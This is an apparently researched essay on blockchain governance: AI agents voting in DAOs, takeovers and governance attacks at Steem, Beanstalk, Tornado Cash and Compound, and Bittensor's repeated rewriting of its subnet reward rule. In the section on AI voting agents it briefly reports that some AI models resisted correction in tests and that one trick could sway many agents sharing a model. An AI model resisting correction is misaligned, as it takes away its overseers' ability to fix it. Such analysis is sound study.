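The comparison with an agent becomes more literal if AI agents do the voting, but few appear to so far. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose data run to 1 September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects involving AI agents and found only 10 that described agents as taking part in governance. Excluding one large general-purpose blockchain, these projects were worth $50 million, out of more than $15 billion for all 855. Projects that mentioned governance usually meant that token buyers could vote. The count relies on how projects describe themselves, so it would miss token holders who privately let an AI model choose their votes.

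Such agents are attractive because many people with votes never use them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research on DAOs, organisations that decide by token vote, as the 2016 investment fund was meant to. In that research, average participation was 6.3 per cent, and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. In the illustration, agents that raised B's turnout from 50 to 90 per cent would turn B's 36 to 30 loss into a 54 to 36 win. But A's stake would keep growing, so B would still have only about ten and a half months.

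*DAO-AI* (2025) gave an AI agent the records of past DAO proposals to test whether it could vote sensibly. Its simulated votes matched the actual results about 93 per cent of the time. An agent that always voted yes would also score well if most proposals passed, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement with past majorities is also a poor guide to how an agent would vote when the majority profits from a bad rule.

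When AI agents vote on a change, the outcome depends heavily on their instructions. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of the UOMI Network, where agents vote for token holders according to rules set in advance. If a holder's rule was to support whatever raises staking income, the agent would keep voting for a faulty reward formula that raised it, until the holder changed the rule. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that people who trust their agents too much may not notice that circumstances have changed, and that others could manipulate even an agent that faithfully represents its owner. If many holders used the same model, one successful trick could change all their votes at once.

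*Toward Web 4.0* proposes limiting the share of votes that AI agents can control, but notes that no current DAO enforces such a limit. Enforcement would be difficult because a blockchain can check the signature on a vote but not whether a person or a program made the decision. By contrast, *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes organisations in which agents govern themselves, arguing that people could not supervise millions of them by hand. But if people can't supervise the agents, voting on the rules may be one of the few controls people have left. Some recent AI models have also resisted correction in tests, although how often depends heavily on the model and the situation.

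## How have small groups taken control of rule changes?

In the invented network that pays for long answers, Group A slowly gains votes because the rules pay it well. Real groups have gained enough votes to control rule changes in months, days or even seconds by buying tokens, borrowing them, or voting with their customers' tokens. A group captures a network's rule changes when it uses this control for its own ends against the other participants. People often disagree about which group did this, as they did on the blockchain Steem in 2020.

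### Steem and Hive

Steem rewards people for blog posts in its own token, STEEM. Elected block producers called witnesses run the chain. According to *SteemOps* (2021), each user can vote for up to 30 witnesses, and the 20 with the most support add blocks, along with one witness from further down the list. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that each vote carries the voter's whole stake, plus the stake of anyone who has named the voter as a proxy.

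Someone with 100 tokens can give 100 votes to each of 30 candidates instead of dividing the tokens among them. A bloc with 51 per cent of the voting stake therefore wins all 20 witness seats if it supports the same 20 candidates. The witnesses choose which software to run, so the bloc that elects them also controls the rules.

Steemit, the company that ran the main website on Steem, had enough stake to worry the other holders. It had mined a large amount of STEEM around the launch, before many others could compete. Brave New Coin quoted a community member who described a "social contract" under which Steemit would spend this stake on Steem's growth and never vote for witnesses with it, but the software did not enforce this promise.

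On 14 February 2020, Steemit's chairman announced the sale of the company to Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain. Sun said the company's stake was 65 million STEEM, although CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* noted that its exact size had always been unclear. The witnesses feared that Sun would not keep the promise, and on 24 February they adopted a soft fork that disabled the stake's voting power.

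A week later, Sun's side got around the freeze by using other tokens. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that on 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex together staked more than 42 million STEEM. The exchanges held these tokens for their customers, who had not been using them to vote. The new votes replaced all 20 top witnesses, and Steemit's stake regained its voting power. Steem releases staked tokens over 13 weeks, so the exchanges had also locked up deposits that customers might want to withdraw.

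Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes the next day. Holders organised a counter-vote, which returned six former witnesses to the top 20, according to *The Steem News @ 3 March 2020* (2020). Steemit's lead blockchain developer and its head of communications resigned.

On 20 March, former witnesses and other opponents of Sun launched Hive, a copy of Steem under their own control. ForkLog reported that users would receive the same balances on Hive as they had on Steem, except for accounts linked to Steemit's founding stake, which would get nothing. Hive also required users to wait 30 days before voting with newly staked tokens. In May, the new witnesses on Steem took about 23.6 million STEEM from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to supporters of Hive.

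Each side accused the other of capture. Sun called the freeze an attack on private property and described the witnesses as malicious hackers. Steemit said in an open letter, reproduced by ForkLog, that the witnesses had also threatened to wipe out existing tokens. The witnesses' supporters called the exchanges' vote a hostile takeover. Both accusations have some basis. The witnesses took away a holder's votes because of what the new owner might do, which also protected their own seats. But Sun's side won by using the tokens of people who had never agreed to take part, which is harder to defend.

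Exchanges still hold many votes that they don't normally use. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs, mentions an exchange that activated the votes attached to its customers' Uniswap tokens and then said it had done so by accident.

### Three attacks on voting systems

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar, let people vote with tokens they had held for only a moment. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately if it had been submitted at least 24 hours earlier. An attacker got the votes with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Lenders don't ask for collateral because the whole transaction fails if the borrower can't repay.

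*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes the attack on Beanstalk on 17 April 2022. The attacker submitted a proposal, waited out the 24-hour waiting period, then borrowed about $1 billion and converted it into tokens with around 80 per cent of the votes. The same transaction approved the proposal, sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker and repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues add that the proposal claimed to donate money to Ukraine.

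Estimates of the loss vary because some include Beanstalk's own tokens. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports a security company's figure that includes them, while *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022) puts the theft of other assets at about $77 million. The developers shut down the voting system and paused the project. They later sold new debt to replace some of the money and relaunched on 6 August, after which a group of keyholders carried out changes instead of the automatic procedure.

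In May 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments on Ethereum, approved an attacker's proposal that looked like one they had accepted before. It contained a function that let the attacker destroy the proposal's program. On 20 May, after the proposal had passed, the attacker destroyed the program and replaced it with malicious code that gave the attacker 1.2 million votes.

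The attacker took 483,000 of the project's TORN tokens and sold most of them for about $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). The payment service kept running because nobody could alter its core contracts. The attacker then proposed to give back control, and the proposal passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none. The attacker had more than twice that many false votes and could have defeated the proposal, so the holders got their voting system back only because the attacker allowed it.

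The dispute at Compound, a lending service, was more like the one at Steem, because the votes were genuine and voters could read what the proposal would do. In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into the group's investment product for a year. Two earlier proposals had failed, but Proposal 289 passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reported that only 57 addresses voted.

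*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced the bloc's votes to 29 wallets that had acquired tokens over the previous four months. The bloc had bought most of its tokens through exchanges and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound. Opponents suspected it of holding about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real number. The bloc also voted late, and 82 per cent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes.

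Humpy argued that the proposal was an investment, and that the contract holding the money would prevent theft. Wintermute, a trading firm that also votes at Compound, replied that Compound could not get the money back unless the Golden Boys agreed to release it. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reported that, under a deal reached on 30 July, Humpy would drop the proposal in return for a plan to pay 30 per cent of Compound's new reserves each year to people who staked COMP. The treasury kept its $24 million, but the bloc won a concession that would benefit large holders like itself.

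### How much stake an attacker needs

Suppose a share *T* of all stake votes, including the attacker's, and a proposal needs a share *θ* of those votes. If everyone else votes no, the attacker needs

*θ* × *T*

of all stake to pass a hostile proposal. Someone who wants to block a correction needs only

(1 − *θ*) × *T*.

At 10 per cent turnout, voters with just over 5 per cent of all stake can pass a rule change by simple majority. A two-thirds rule raises this to 6.7 per cent, but it also lets anyone with slightly more than 3.3 per cent block a correction that all the other voters support.

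| Turnout | Stake to pass, simple majority | Stake to pass, two-thirds rule | Stake to block, two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |

The formula can understate the stake an attacker needs, because *T* includes the attacker's own votes. If holders with 10 per cent of the stake vote against a proposal, the attacker needs more than 10 per cent to win by a simple majority, or more than 20 per cent under a two-thirds rule. A project's usual turnout is therefore a useful guide to the stake needed only if the attacker can surprise the other voters.

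At Compound, the two sides together cast about 1.32 million votes out of a total supply of 10 million COMP, a turnout of 13.2 per cent. A simple majority required 6.6 per cent of the supply, and the winning bloc had 6.8 per cent. The opponents lost with 6.3 per cent, even though that exceeded Compound's average total turnout, which Feichtinger and colleagues had measured at 5.1 per cent.

Proposal 289 would have failed under a two-thirds rule, because it would have needed about 1.27 million votes to overcome the same opposition. But under that rule the bloc could also have used its 682,191 votes to block any change with fewer than about 1.36 million votes in favor, more than twice the number its opponents cast. Like Group A, the bloc could have protected a rule that paid it well just by voting no.

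### Turnout and concentration

Measured turnout is usually closer to the top of the table than the bottom. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, an average of 5 per cent of all tokens were used to vote. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54 DAOs using data from October 2026 and found a median turnout of 4.3 per cent in the 50 with usable figures.

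A few participants control most of the votes that are cast. Many DAOs let holders delegate their votes, as Tezos and Solana do, and Madhwal and colleagues had data on the delegates of 52 such DAOs. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, two delegates were enough for a majority, and the ten largest controlled 98 per cent.

Many DAOs also set a quorum, a minimum number of votes, to prevent a handful of people from passing a proposal when few others vote. Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of the 38 DAOs where the delegated votes were enough to meet it. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total delegated votes, so they could not pass anything, including a correction, until more holders delegated their tokens.

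These figures show who could control a vote, but the largest delegates may never have abused their position. The sample also leaves out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain, where voting is usually free. Still, an attacker has fewer people to persuade when votes are delegated. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that bribing delegates could be cheaper than bribing owners, because delegates lose no money if the tokens delegated to them fall in price. Most delegates are publicly known, though, and would risk their reputations or even prosecution.

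Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that requiring people to register or stake tokens before voting, and allowing them to delegate, all contributed to the concentration of governance power, although these rules were supposed to help. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which project owners, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide the outcome alone in 7.54 per cent of them.

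In the worst case, nobody else votes. Synthetify, a project on Solana, had been inactive for months when an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months in 2023 to see whether anyone would react. When nobody did, the attacker hid the theft of the project's funds in another proposal, which passed without opposition.

### Cheap votes in 2026

In several attacks in 2026, votes cost far less than the assets they controlled. Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down, still hosted two applications holding $9.5 million. White reported in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on tokens and used them to pass a vote that gave them control of both applications.

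In August an attacker reportedly spent $951 on voting tokens in Term Labs, a lending project, and drained about $8.5 million. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) noted that the attack did not rely on a contract bug. In October a last-minute vote gave someone control of Hifi Finance, and about $1 million in collateral was moved out, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*.

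A token's price mainly reflects what buyers expect to gain from owning it, so when a project declines, its voting tokens can become almost worthless while its contracts still hold other people's money. Similarly, if an AI network's token collapsed while customers still relied on its models, someone could cheaply buy enough votes to change what the models were for.

The attacker at Neutron kept $1.8 million. The rest could still be recovered because validators paused Neutron and then the Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, for about 24 hours. During the pause, they moved roughly 1.73 million of the Hub's ATOM tokens from the attacker's wallet to one that a group of validator companies controlled. As on Sui in 2025, a small group was able to limit the damage because it could override the ledger.

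In another case that August, the exchange Binance noticed a suspicious proposal less than 48 hours before it would have taken effect. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, estimated that a treasury of about $1.2 million was at risk. The project had set a low threshold for submitting proposals.

### Waiting periods, locks and vetoes

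Networks have responded to these attacks mainly by slowing votes down, making voters commit their tokens for longer, or giving somebody the power to cancel a result. These defences would have had very different effects in the four main cases.

| Case | 30-day wait before new tokens can vote | Delay between approval and execution | Veto by trusted keyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steem | Stops the exchanges, but not Steemit's existing stake | Gives holders time to organise | Depends which side holds the keys |
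| Beanstalk | Stops the attack | Gives developers time to pause the project | Works if someone reads the code in time |
| Tornado Cash | Little effect, since other holders approved the proposal | Works only if someone spots the trick | Works only if someone spots the trick |
| Compound | Little effect on tokens bought months earlier | Gave the two sides two days to negotiate | Would probably have stopped it |

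A wait before voting works best against attackers who borrow their tokens. Even a few minutes would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, because the attacker had to repay the loan in the same transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes weighting votes by time, which would make a loan lasting one transaction nearly useless. Compound already counted the tokens each voter had before voting began, but this didn't stop its attackers, who had been buying tokens for months.

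A delay after a vote gives people time to find a problem, but Madhwal and colleagues point out that somebody must also be able to stop the proposal. Otherwise, users can only watch it take effect or withdraw their money first. Pahari and colleagues found nine DAOs with on-chain voting and no such delay. At Tornado Cash, holders would have needed a closer inspection of the code, or a rule that the executed program must match the one they approved. The co-founder of the security firm CertiK told Fortune (2023) that outside audits of proposals were necessary, but that auditing every one would be slow and expensive.

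The opponents of Compound's Proposal 289 mainly needed more time at the end of the vote. Until the last 34 minutes, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favour, well below the quorum of 400,000. Pahari and colleagues describe two rules used by other DAOs that would have helped. Three DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido, which manages staked ether, accepts only votes against a proposal on the final day. Under either rule, the opponents would have seen the size of the bloc supporting the proposal while they could still respond.

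Locks keep people from selling their tokens for some time after a vote, so that voters share in any loss they cause. This assumes the voter owns the tokens and cares about their price. Steem already had a 13-week lock in 2020, but the exchanges' customers bore most of the risk. A lock would also do little to deter someone who had paid $951 for the chance to take $8.5 million.

Vetoes have the best record against bought votes, although the sample is small. Pahari and colleagues classified ten of the 28 incidents in the survey by Feichtinger and colleagues as attempts to gain control by acquiring tokens. Five failed, each time because a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but didn't use it, and the attack succeeded.

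After Proposal 289, Compound gave a group of keyholders the power to cancel malicious proposals, with an expiry date so that token holders would have to renew it. Records on Tally, a website for on-chain voting, show that the power expired in February 2025 before holders had renewed it. It expired again that September. A later proposal was to extend it to 2030. This would make another lapse less likely but give holders fewer chances to reconsider who has the power.

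A veto also lets its holders overrule an honest majority. At Venus, another lending project, most votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the veto holder cancelled it. The same power could stop a majority from correcting a reward formula, and the veto holder would not need to own any tokens.

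## What happened when Bittensor rewrote its reward rule?

Bittensor's developers could change what the network paid for without a vote, because three keyholders could approve new code. Six times between February 2025 and July 2026, they rewrote the rule that divides rewards among subnets. In October 2026 they let subnet owners choose how to divide the rewards inside each subnet. Several of these changes fixed a fault in the previous rule. But every version since February 2025 has paid subnets for attracting money to their tokens, without measuring how good their AI work is.

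| In force from | What decided a subnet's share of new TAO |
|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Votes by the largest validators |
| February 2025 | The price of the subnet's token |
| November 2025 | The net flow of TAO into the subnet |
| May 2026 | Net flow, minus the network's own subsidy |
| June 2026 | Price, reduced for older subnets and for those that withheld miners' pay |
| July 2026 (version 431) | Price, reduced only for withheld pay |
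| July 2026 (version 440) | The same, with much less for subnets below a bar |

### From a score to a payment

Yuma Consensus is the formula that combines validators' scores by stake and lowers any score above the consensus. Each subnet normally runs it about every 72 minutes to work out payments. Bittensor illustrates it with three validators, who each divide a total score of 1 among three miners.

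| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B | 35% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C | 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

After lowering A's score for miner 1 from 0.60 to 0.20, the formula weights the scores by stake, which gives miner 1

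0.40 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.175.

The total for all three miners is 0.67, so miner 1 gets 26.1 per cent of the pay, compared with 33.5 per cent without the consensus step. The step stops a validator with a minority of the stake from inflating a favoured miner's pay, but if validators with most of the stake make the same mistake, the formula still bases pay on that mistake.

Since February 2025, miners have earned their subnet's own token. A miner who needs TAO sells these tokens to the subnet's pool, a reserve of TAO and subnet tokens that anyone can trade with. Staking TAO in a subnet means buying its tokens from the pool.

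The network-wide rule decides how much new TAO goes to each subnet. The chain creates 0.5 TAO per block, or about 3,600 a day, half as much as before December 2025. It adds each subnet's share to that subnet's pool, up to a limit, so miners can sell more tokens before the price falls far. It spends anything left over on buying the subnet's tokens, which pushes their price up. A subnet that gets no TAO can still pay its miners in tokens, but they may not be able to sell them for much.

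### From votes to prices

In March 2024, according to Bittensor, the network had 32 subnets, and the 64 validators with the most staked TAO, called the root network, set each subnet's percentage of new TAO. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) gives two reasons why the developers replaced the root network: validators voted in proportion to stake, so a group much smaller than 64 effectively decided, and a fixed set of validators could not properly evaluate an ever-growing number of subnets. Gaspar has a financial interest in the subject, as a strategist at the trading firm FalconX and the owner of SubnetStats, a Bittensor data provider. The report discloses that Gaspar will benefit if it increases interest in the network.

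The replacement, called dynamic TAO, gave every subnet its own token and let buyers of those tokens rank the subnets. Bankless' *Bittensor's Huge Upgrade* described this as a way to tie each subnet's value to genuine demand. A subnet's share of new TAO was its token price divided by the sum of all subnets' token prices. If there were only three subnets, with tokens priced at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 TAO, they would receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of new TAO.

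One problem with basing rewards on price is that price reflects past buying. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so a token costs 0.1 TAO, and that trades keep the product of the two amounts constant. If buyers add 100 TAO, the price rises to 0.121. If holders then take out 20 TAO, the price falls only to about 0.117. Money is now leaving the subnet, but the price is still 17 per cent higher than at the start, so the price rule still pays the subnet more than it did then. Learn Bittensor's *Net Tao Flow Algorithm* called this a crucial flaw and proposed basing rewards on the flow of money instead.

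The flow rule was also meant to end what Learn Bittensor's *Coinbase Implementation* calls "TAO treasury" gaming, and to reward active use over accumulated liquidity. Capital had already distorted rewards in Bittensor's early versions. For example, according to Tokenomist, subnet 28 won more emission by concentrating stake and aligning validators, without producing especially good AI.

### Paying for flows

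The flow rule, known as Taoflow, took effect in November 2025, and Taostats' *Tao Flow* projected that it would decide all TAO emission by December. For each subnet, the chain subtracted the TAO people withdrew from the TAO they staked, and kept a running average of the result in which each amount's weight halved every 30 days. Subnets with a negative average got nothing, and the others shared the new TAO in proportion to their averages. If three subnets had averages of 60, 30 and −50, they would get two-thirds, one-third and nothing.

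Subnets soon found ways to raise their flows. Gaspar reports that some of the largest, including Chutes and Lium, were spending all or most of their revenue on buying back their own tokens. According to TAO Daily's *Tao Templar Breaks Down the Burn Types on Bittensor*, Lium was destroying about $13,000 worth of its tokens a day by June 2026, and six of roughly 126 subnets had such a programme. A buyback funded by customers shows that the subnet has customers, but the flow rule would have counted one funded by an owner's savings or an investor's loan in the same way. Subnets also can't use the money they spend on buybacks to improve their service.

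Withholding miners' pay was another way to raise a subnet's flow. If validators assign miners' rewards to a key that belongs to the subnet's owner, the chain withholds the tokens and by default destroys them. Bittensor's users call this miner burn. Suppose people stake 100 TAO in a subnet over a month and its miners sell tokens for 80 TAO to cover their costs, so the net flow is 20 TAO. If the subnet stops paying its miners, they have nothing to sell and the flow rises to 100 TAO, although the subnet has no new customers and its miners have less reason to work.

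In November 2025, 42 subnets burned none of their miners' rewards, according to a governance item tracked by Alea Research (2025). By 16 April 2026 that number had fallen to 20, and 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99 per cent, according to Taostats figures that Gaspar cites. More than half the subnets in a network meant to pay for AI work were therefore paying their miners almost nothing. Gaspar's financial interest is a reason to be careful with the report's more optimistic passages, but it was no reason to exaggerate this number.

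A high burn rate alone doesn't show that a subnet was gaming the rule, because some subnets had other reasons for burning rewards. Templar burned half of its miners' rewards while training a 72-billion-parameter model. Afterwards it held a contest to make training software more efficient and raised the burn rate to 95 per cent. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* describes the higher rate as part of the contest's design.

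Still, the buybacks and much of the burning fit Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The flow of money into a subnet may have been a fair sign of people's interest when nobody earned anything by raising it. Once the flow determined a subnet's income, owners had a reason to produce it directly.

### Subtracting the subsidy

The network itself also affected the flows. It added TAO to the pools of successful subnets and bought their tokens, which supported prices and gave holders less reason to sell. TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* describes the result as a partly circular subsidy, since a subnet's past emission helped it earn more.

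The next version subtracted this support. If stakers added a net 50 TAO to a subnet while the network put in 40 and took out 10 through automatic sales, the subnet scored 50 − 30 = 20. GitHub release notes copied by NewReleases list this change in the 27 May 2026 deployment.

The new rule had a feedback problem of its own. igoraxz (2026), the developer who contributed the rule, pointed out that when fewer subnets qualify, each receives more emission. The rule counts that emission as a subsidy, so even fewer subnets qualify in the next round. The May release already contained an adjustment for this, along with a test to check that the number of eligible subnets did not shrink.

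On 8 June, in a draft code change titled *Miner incentive tao outflow* (2026), igoraxz described another gap in the reward rule. A subnet could send its miners' rewards to wallets it secretly controlled and keep the tokens there. Because the chain would record no sale, the subnet would avoid the loss of score that a subnet with real miners took whenever they sold. The draft would have counted all miners' pay as if they had sold it. Two weeks later the developers abandoned flow-based rewards.

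### Back to prices, with conditions

TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* explains the decision by describing how an owner of several subnets could profit by moving money between them. Suppose the owner buys tokens in one subnet and adds 100 to its flow score. After 30 days the score has decayed to 50. If the owner then sells all the tokens, the score falls to −50, which pays no less than zero. The owner can now use the same money to add 100 to a second subnet's score. By the time the owner returns to the first subnet, much of its −50 has decayed too.

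Under a price rule, buying a subnet's tokens raises its share and selling them lowers it again, with a delay because the chain averages prices over time. Moving money around therefore gains nothing over leaving it in one place, although an owner can still raise a subnet's share by buying its tokens and holding them. The developers had objected in November 2025 that old purchases affected prices for too long, but by June 2026 the problem with using flows was that old sales stopped counting.

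The change that unconst (2026) proposed in *Price-based emissions with miner-burn scaling (+ locked transfer flags)* entered the code on 22 June, the day it was submitted. It made each subnet's share proportional to

root proportion × price × (1 − miner burn).

Root proportion is a factor that shrinks as a subnet issues more tokens. Targon, one of the older subnets, had issued about 5.9 million by August, which would have given it a factor of 14 per cent. A subnet with 1 million tokens would have had a factor of 49 per cent and received about three and a half times as much new TAO at the same price. TAO Daily called this a deliberate way to help new subnets get started. The developers removed the factor within weeks, and Arbos (2026) explained in *The V431 Upgrade* that it put older subnets at a structural disadvantage. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only on whether the effect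 was desirable.

The last factor penalised subnets for withholding miners' pay. Learn Bittensor's *Miner Burn* explains that a subnet that withholds 75 per cent keeps only a quarter of its normal share, and one that withholds everything gets none. On 27 July, 35 of 128 subnets were still withholding everything and another 32 were withholding part, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* (2026). The average amount withheld was about 43 per cent. If that is a simple average, no more than about 55 subnets can have been withholding 99 per cent or more, compared with 67 in April. The penalty therefore seems to have worked to some extent, although other things also changed in those months. Taostats' *Runtime 445 (release v445)* (2026) records that the developers later removed the penalty and then restored it on 12 August.

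An owner could still avoid the penalty by secretly mining under other keys, because the penalty counts only rewards sent to keys that the chain lists as the owner's. TAO Daily's explanation of the new rule treats measuring "good mining" on the chain as futile. It leaves that judgement to validators, who can cut the share of a subnet that only pretends to do work by redirecting its miner rewards. If the validators are inactive, the judgement falls to the network's keyholders.

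### The emission gate

The price rule still paid subnets that nobody used, as long as their tokens had a price. Bittensor has 128 places for subnets, and this income made even an idle place worth owning. Bittensor complained in *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) that new teams had to pay about 1,300 TAO for a place, and that most went into debt to do so. At the July price in Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026), 1,300 TAO was worth about $245,000.

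The developers' solution, the emission gate, sharply reduces payments to subnets below a certain level of demand. Let *s* be a subnet's share of total demand, measured by token price and adjusted for withheld pay, and let *θ* be the bar. The subnet's weight is

*s* × *s*³ / (*s*³ + *θ*³).

The chain then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so the shares add up to 100 per cent. The original version set the bar by ranking the subnets by demand and going down the list until it had covered 61 per cent of the total. The subnet where it stopped was the bar.

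Suppose a network has three subnets, with four-sevenths, two-sevenths and one-seventh of the demand. The largest covers 57.1 per cent, which is not enough, so the second-largest becomes the bar.

| Demand | Share without the gate | Factor *s*³ / (*s*³ + *θ*³) | Weight | Share with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*θ* | 57.1% | 8/9 | 16/9 × *θ* | 76.2% |
| *θ* | 28.6% | 1/2 | 1/2 × *θ* | 21.4% |
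| *θ*/2 | 14.3% | 1/9 | 1/18 × *θ* | 2.4% |

The largest subnet has four times the demand of the smallest. Without the gate it receives four times as much TAO, and with the gate it receives 32 times as much.

The developers projected that, on the real network, the top eight subnets' share of emission would rise from 32.8 to 52.7 per cent, while the share going to the 94 subnets below the bar would fall from 38.4 to 12.5 per cent. They used only token prices and assumed that every subnet could receive emission.

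With the gate running, the bar was higher than projected. Taostats found it at the 18th subnet on 27 July, rather than the 33rd. This was probably because the penalty for withholding pay, which the projection left out, had concentrated the remaining demand in fewer subnets. Subnets below the bar had about 38 per cent of the demand but received about 10 per cent of the emission, while Chutes alone received about a sixth of the emission.

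The developers soon changed how they set the bar. A short program in Bittensor's code, *migrate_reset_emission_gate_bar.rs*, discards the old value so that the chain can use the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet instead. The bar was 1.339 per cent of demand on 27 July, and Bittensor's preview, based on August data, put it at 0.79 per cent under the new method. For a subnet with 1 per cent of demand, this raises the gate's factor from 29 to 67 per cent, so the new method could more than double the subnet's weight even if its work and token stayed the same.

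### Letting owners set the split

The October 2026 upgrade, version 481, changed how rewards are divided within each subnet but not how they are divided between subnets. Until then, 18 per cent of a subnet's newly issued rewards had gone to its owner, 41 per cent to miners, and 41 per cent to validators and the people who stake with them. According to Bittensor, owners can now take between 0 and 33 per cent and change the split once a week. Miners must get at least 33 per cent, and validators can get at most 50 per cent.

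The new rule lets a subnet's owner offer miners more where the work requires expensive hardware. But it also lets an owner take 33 per cent and cut miners to 33, leaving 34 for validators. Competition could discourage this, because miners can move to another subnet and token buyers may see a large share for the owner as a bad sign. The old split stayed in place until an owner changed it, so the upgrade had no immediate effect on anyone's pay.

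### Was this correction or substitution?

Whether the new rules were improvements depends on what Bittensor was trying to reward. *Net Tao Flow Algorithm* states that emission should reward subnets for drawing TAO into their pools, which it calls "the primary activity that injections are meant to incentivize". By that standard, switching from prices to flows was a correction, because flows measure the activity directly. If the aim is good AI work, however, the switch replaced one indirect measure with another.

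Some changes were improvements by either standard. Paying an owner to move the same money between two subnets serves no reasonable purpose, nor does giving a subnet more for refusing to pay its miners. The decisions to help new subnets and then to stop helping them are harder to call corrections, because they reflect a choice about whom to favour.

There is a reasonable case for using demand to value subnets. One subnet rents out computing power while another trains a model, and no common test could compare them. Validators can judge the work inside each subnet, and buyers who risk their own money have a reason to find out which subnets have good products and paying customers. Stock markets value very different companies in a similar way.

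But the market for subnet tokens is small. On 1 May 2026 only about 21 per cent of TAO was staked in subnets. In the week before, the 20 largest holders accounted for most of the trading in more than a third of subnets, and only nine subnets had over 1,000 traders, according to Gaspar. A price can therefore depend on a few people, possibly including the subnet's owner.

Emission also affects the price that is supposed to justify it. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) notes that under both the price rule and the flow rule, subnets that attract more capital receive more emission, which creates a reinforcing loop. The gate strengthens this loop for subnets near the bar. The developers estimated that a subnet ranked 36th would gain about 26 per cent more emission from a 10 per cent rise in demand, and they welcomed this as a reward for growth.

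The effect can be large. Suppose that each 1 per cent of extra emission raises a subnet's token price by *b* per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in price brings *g* per cent more emission. If *b* × *g* is less than 1, an initial price rise of 1 per cent grows to

1 / (1 − *b* × *g*) per cent.

Without the gate, *g* is about 1 for a small subnet. If *b* is 0.3 (an invented figure), the 1 per cent rise becomes about 1.4 per cent. At the bar, *g* is 2.5 and the same rise becomes 4 per cent. If *b* were 0.4 or more, the price would keep climbing until the subnet was far enough above the bar for *g* to fall. The same arithmetic applies to a fall in price. Two subnets doing equally good work could therefore end up with very different rewards if one had a slightly better month. An owner who buys tokens to push up the price also gets a larger effect for the same money near the bar than anywhere above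 it.

It is hard to tell which version produced the best AI, because the developers changed the rules so often. The version that subtracted the subsidy lasted about a month, roughly the time a payment took to lose half its weight in the average. The number of subnets doubled from 64 to 128 after dynamic TAO began, and the rate at which new TAO was created halved, so even a clear improvement in the subnets' work could have several causes. *Root Reborn* reports that miners were earning 2,192 TAO a day in July "for useful work", but that number measures what the network paid, not how useful the work was.

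People can still judge a subnet's work directly and act on it. In May 2026 the developers added a switch that stops emission to a subnet whatever its token price. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week* described it as a sharper tool against unproductive subnets. Only someone with the network's master permission can use it. Dynamic TAO had taken the job of judging subnets away from 64 validators because too few people were deciding, and the switch gave part of that job to an even smaller group.

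## Who can change Bittensor's rules, and what can dissenters do?

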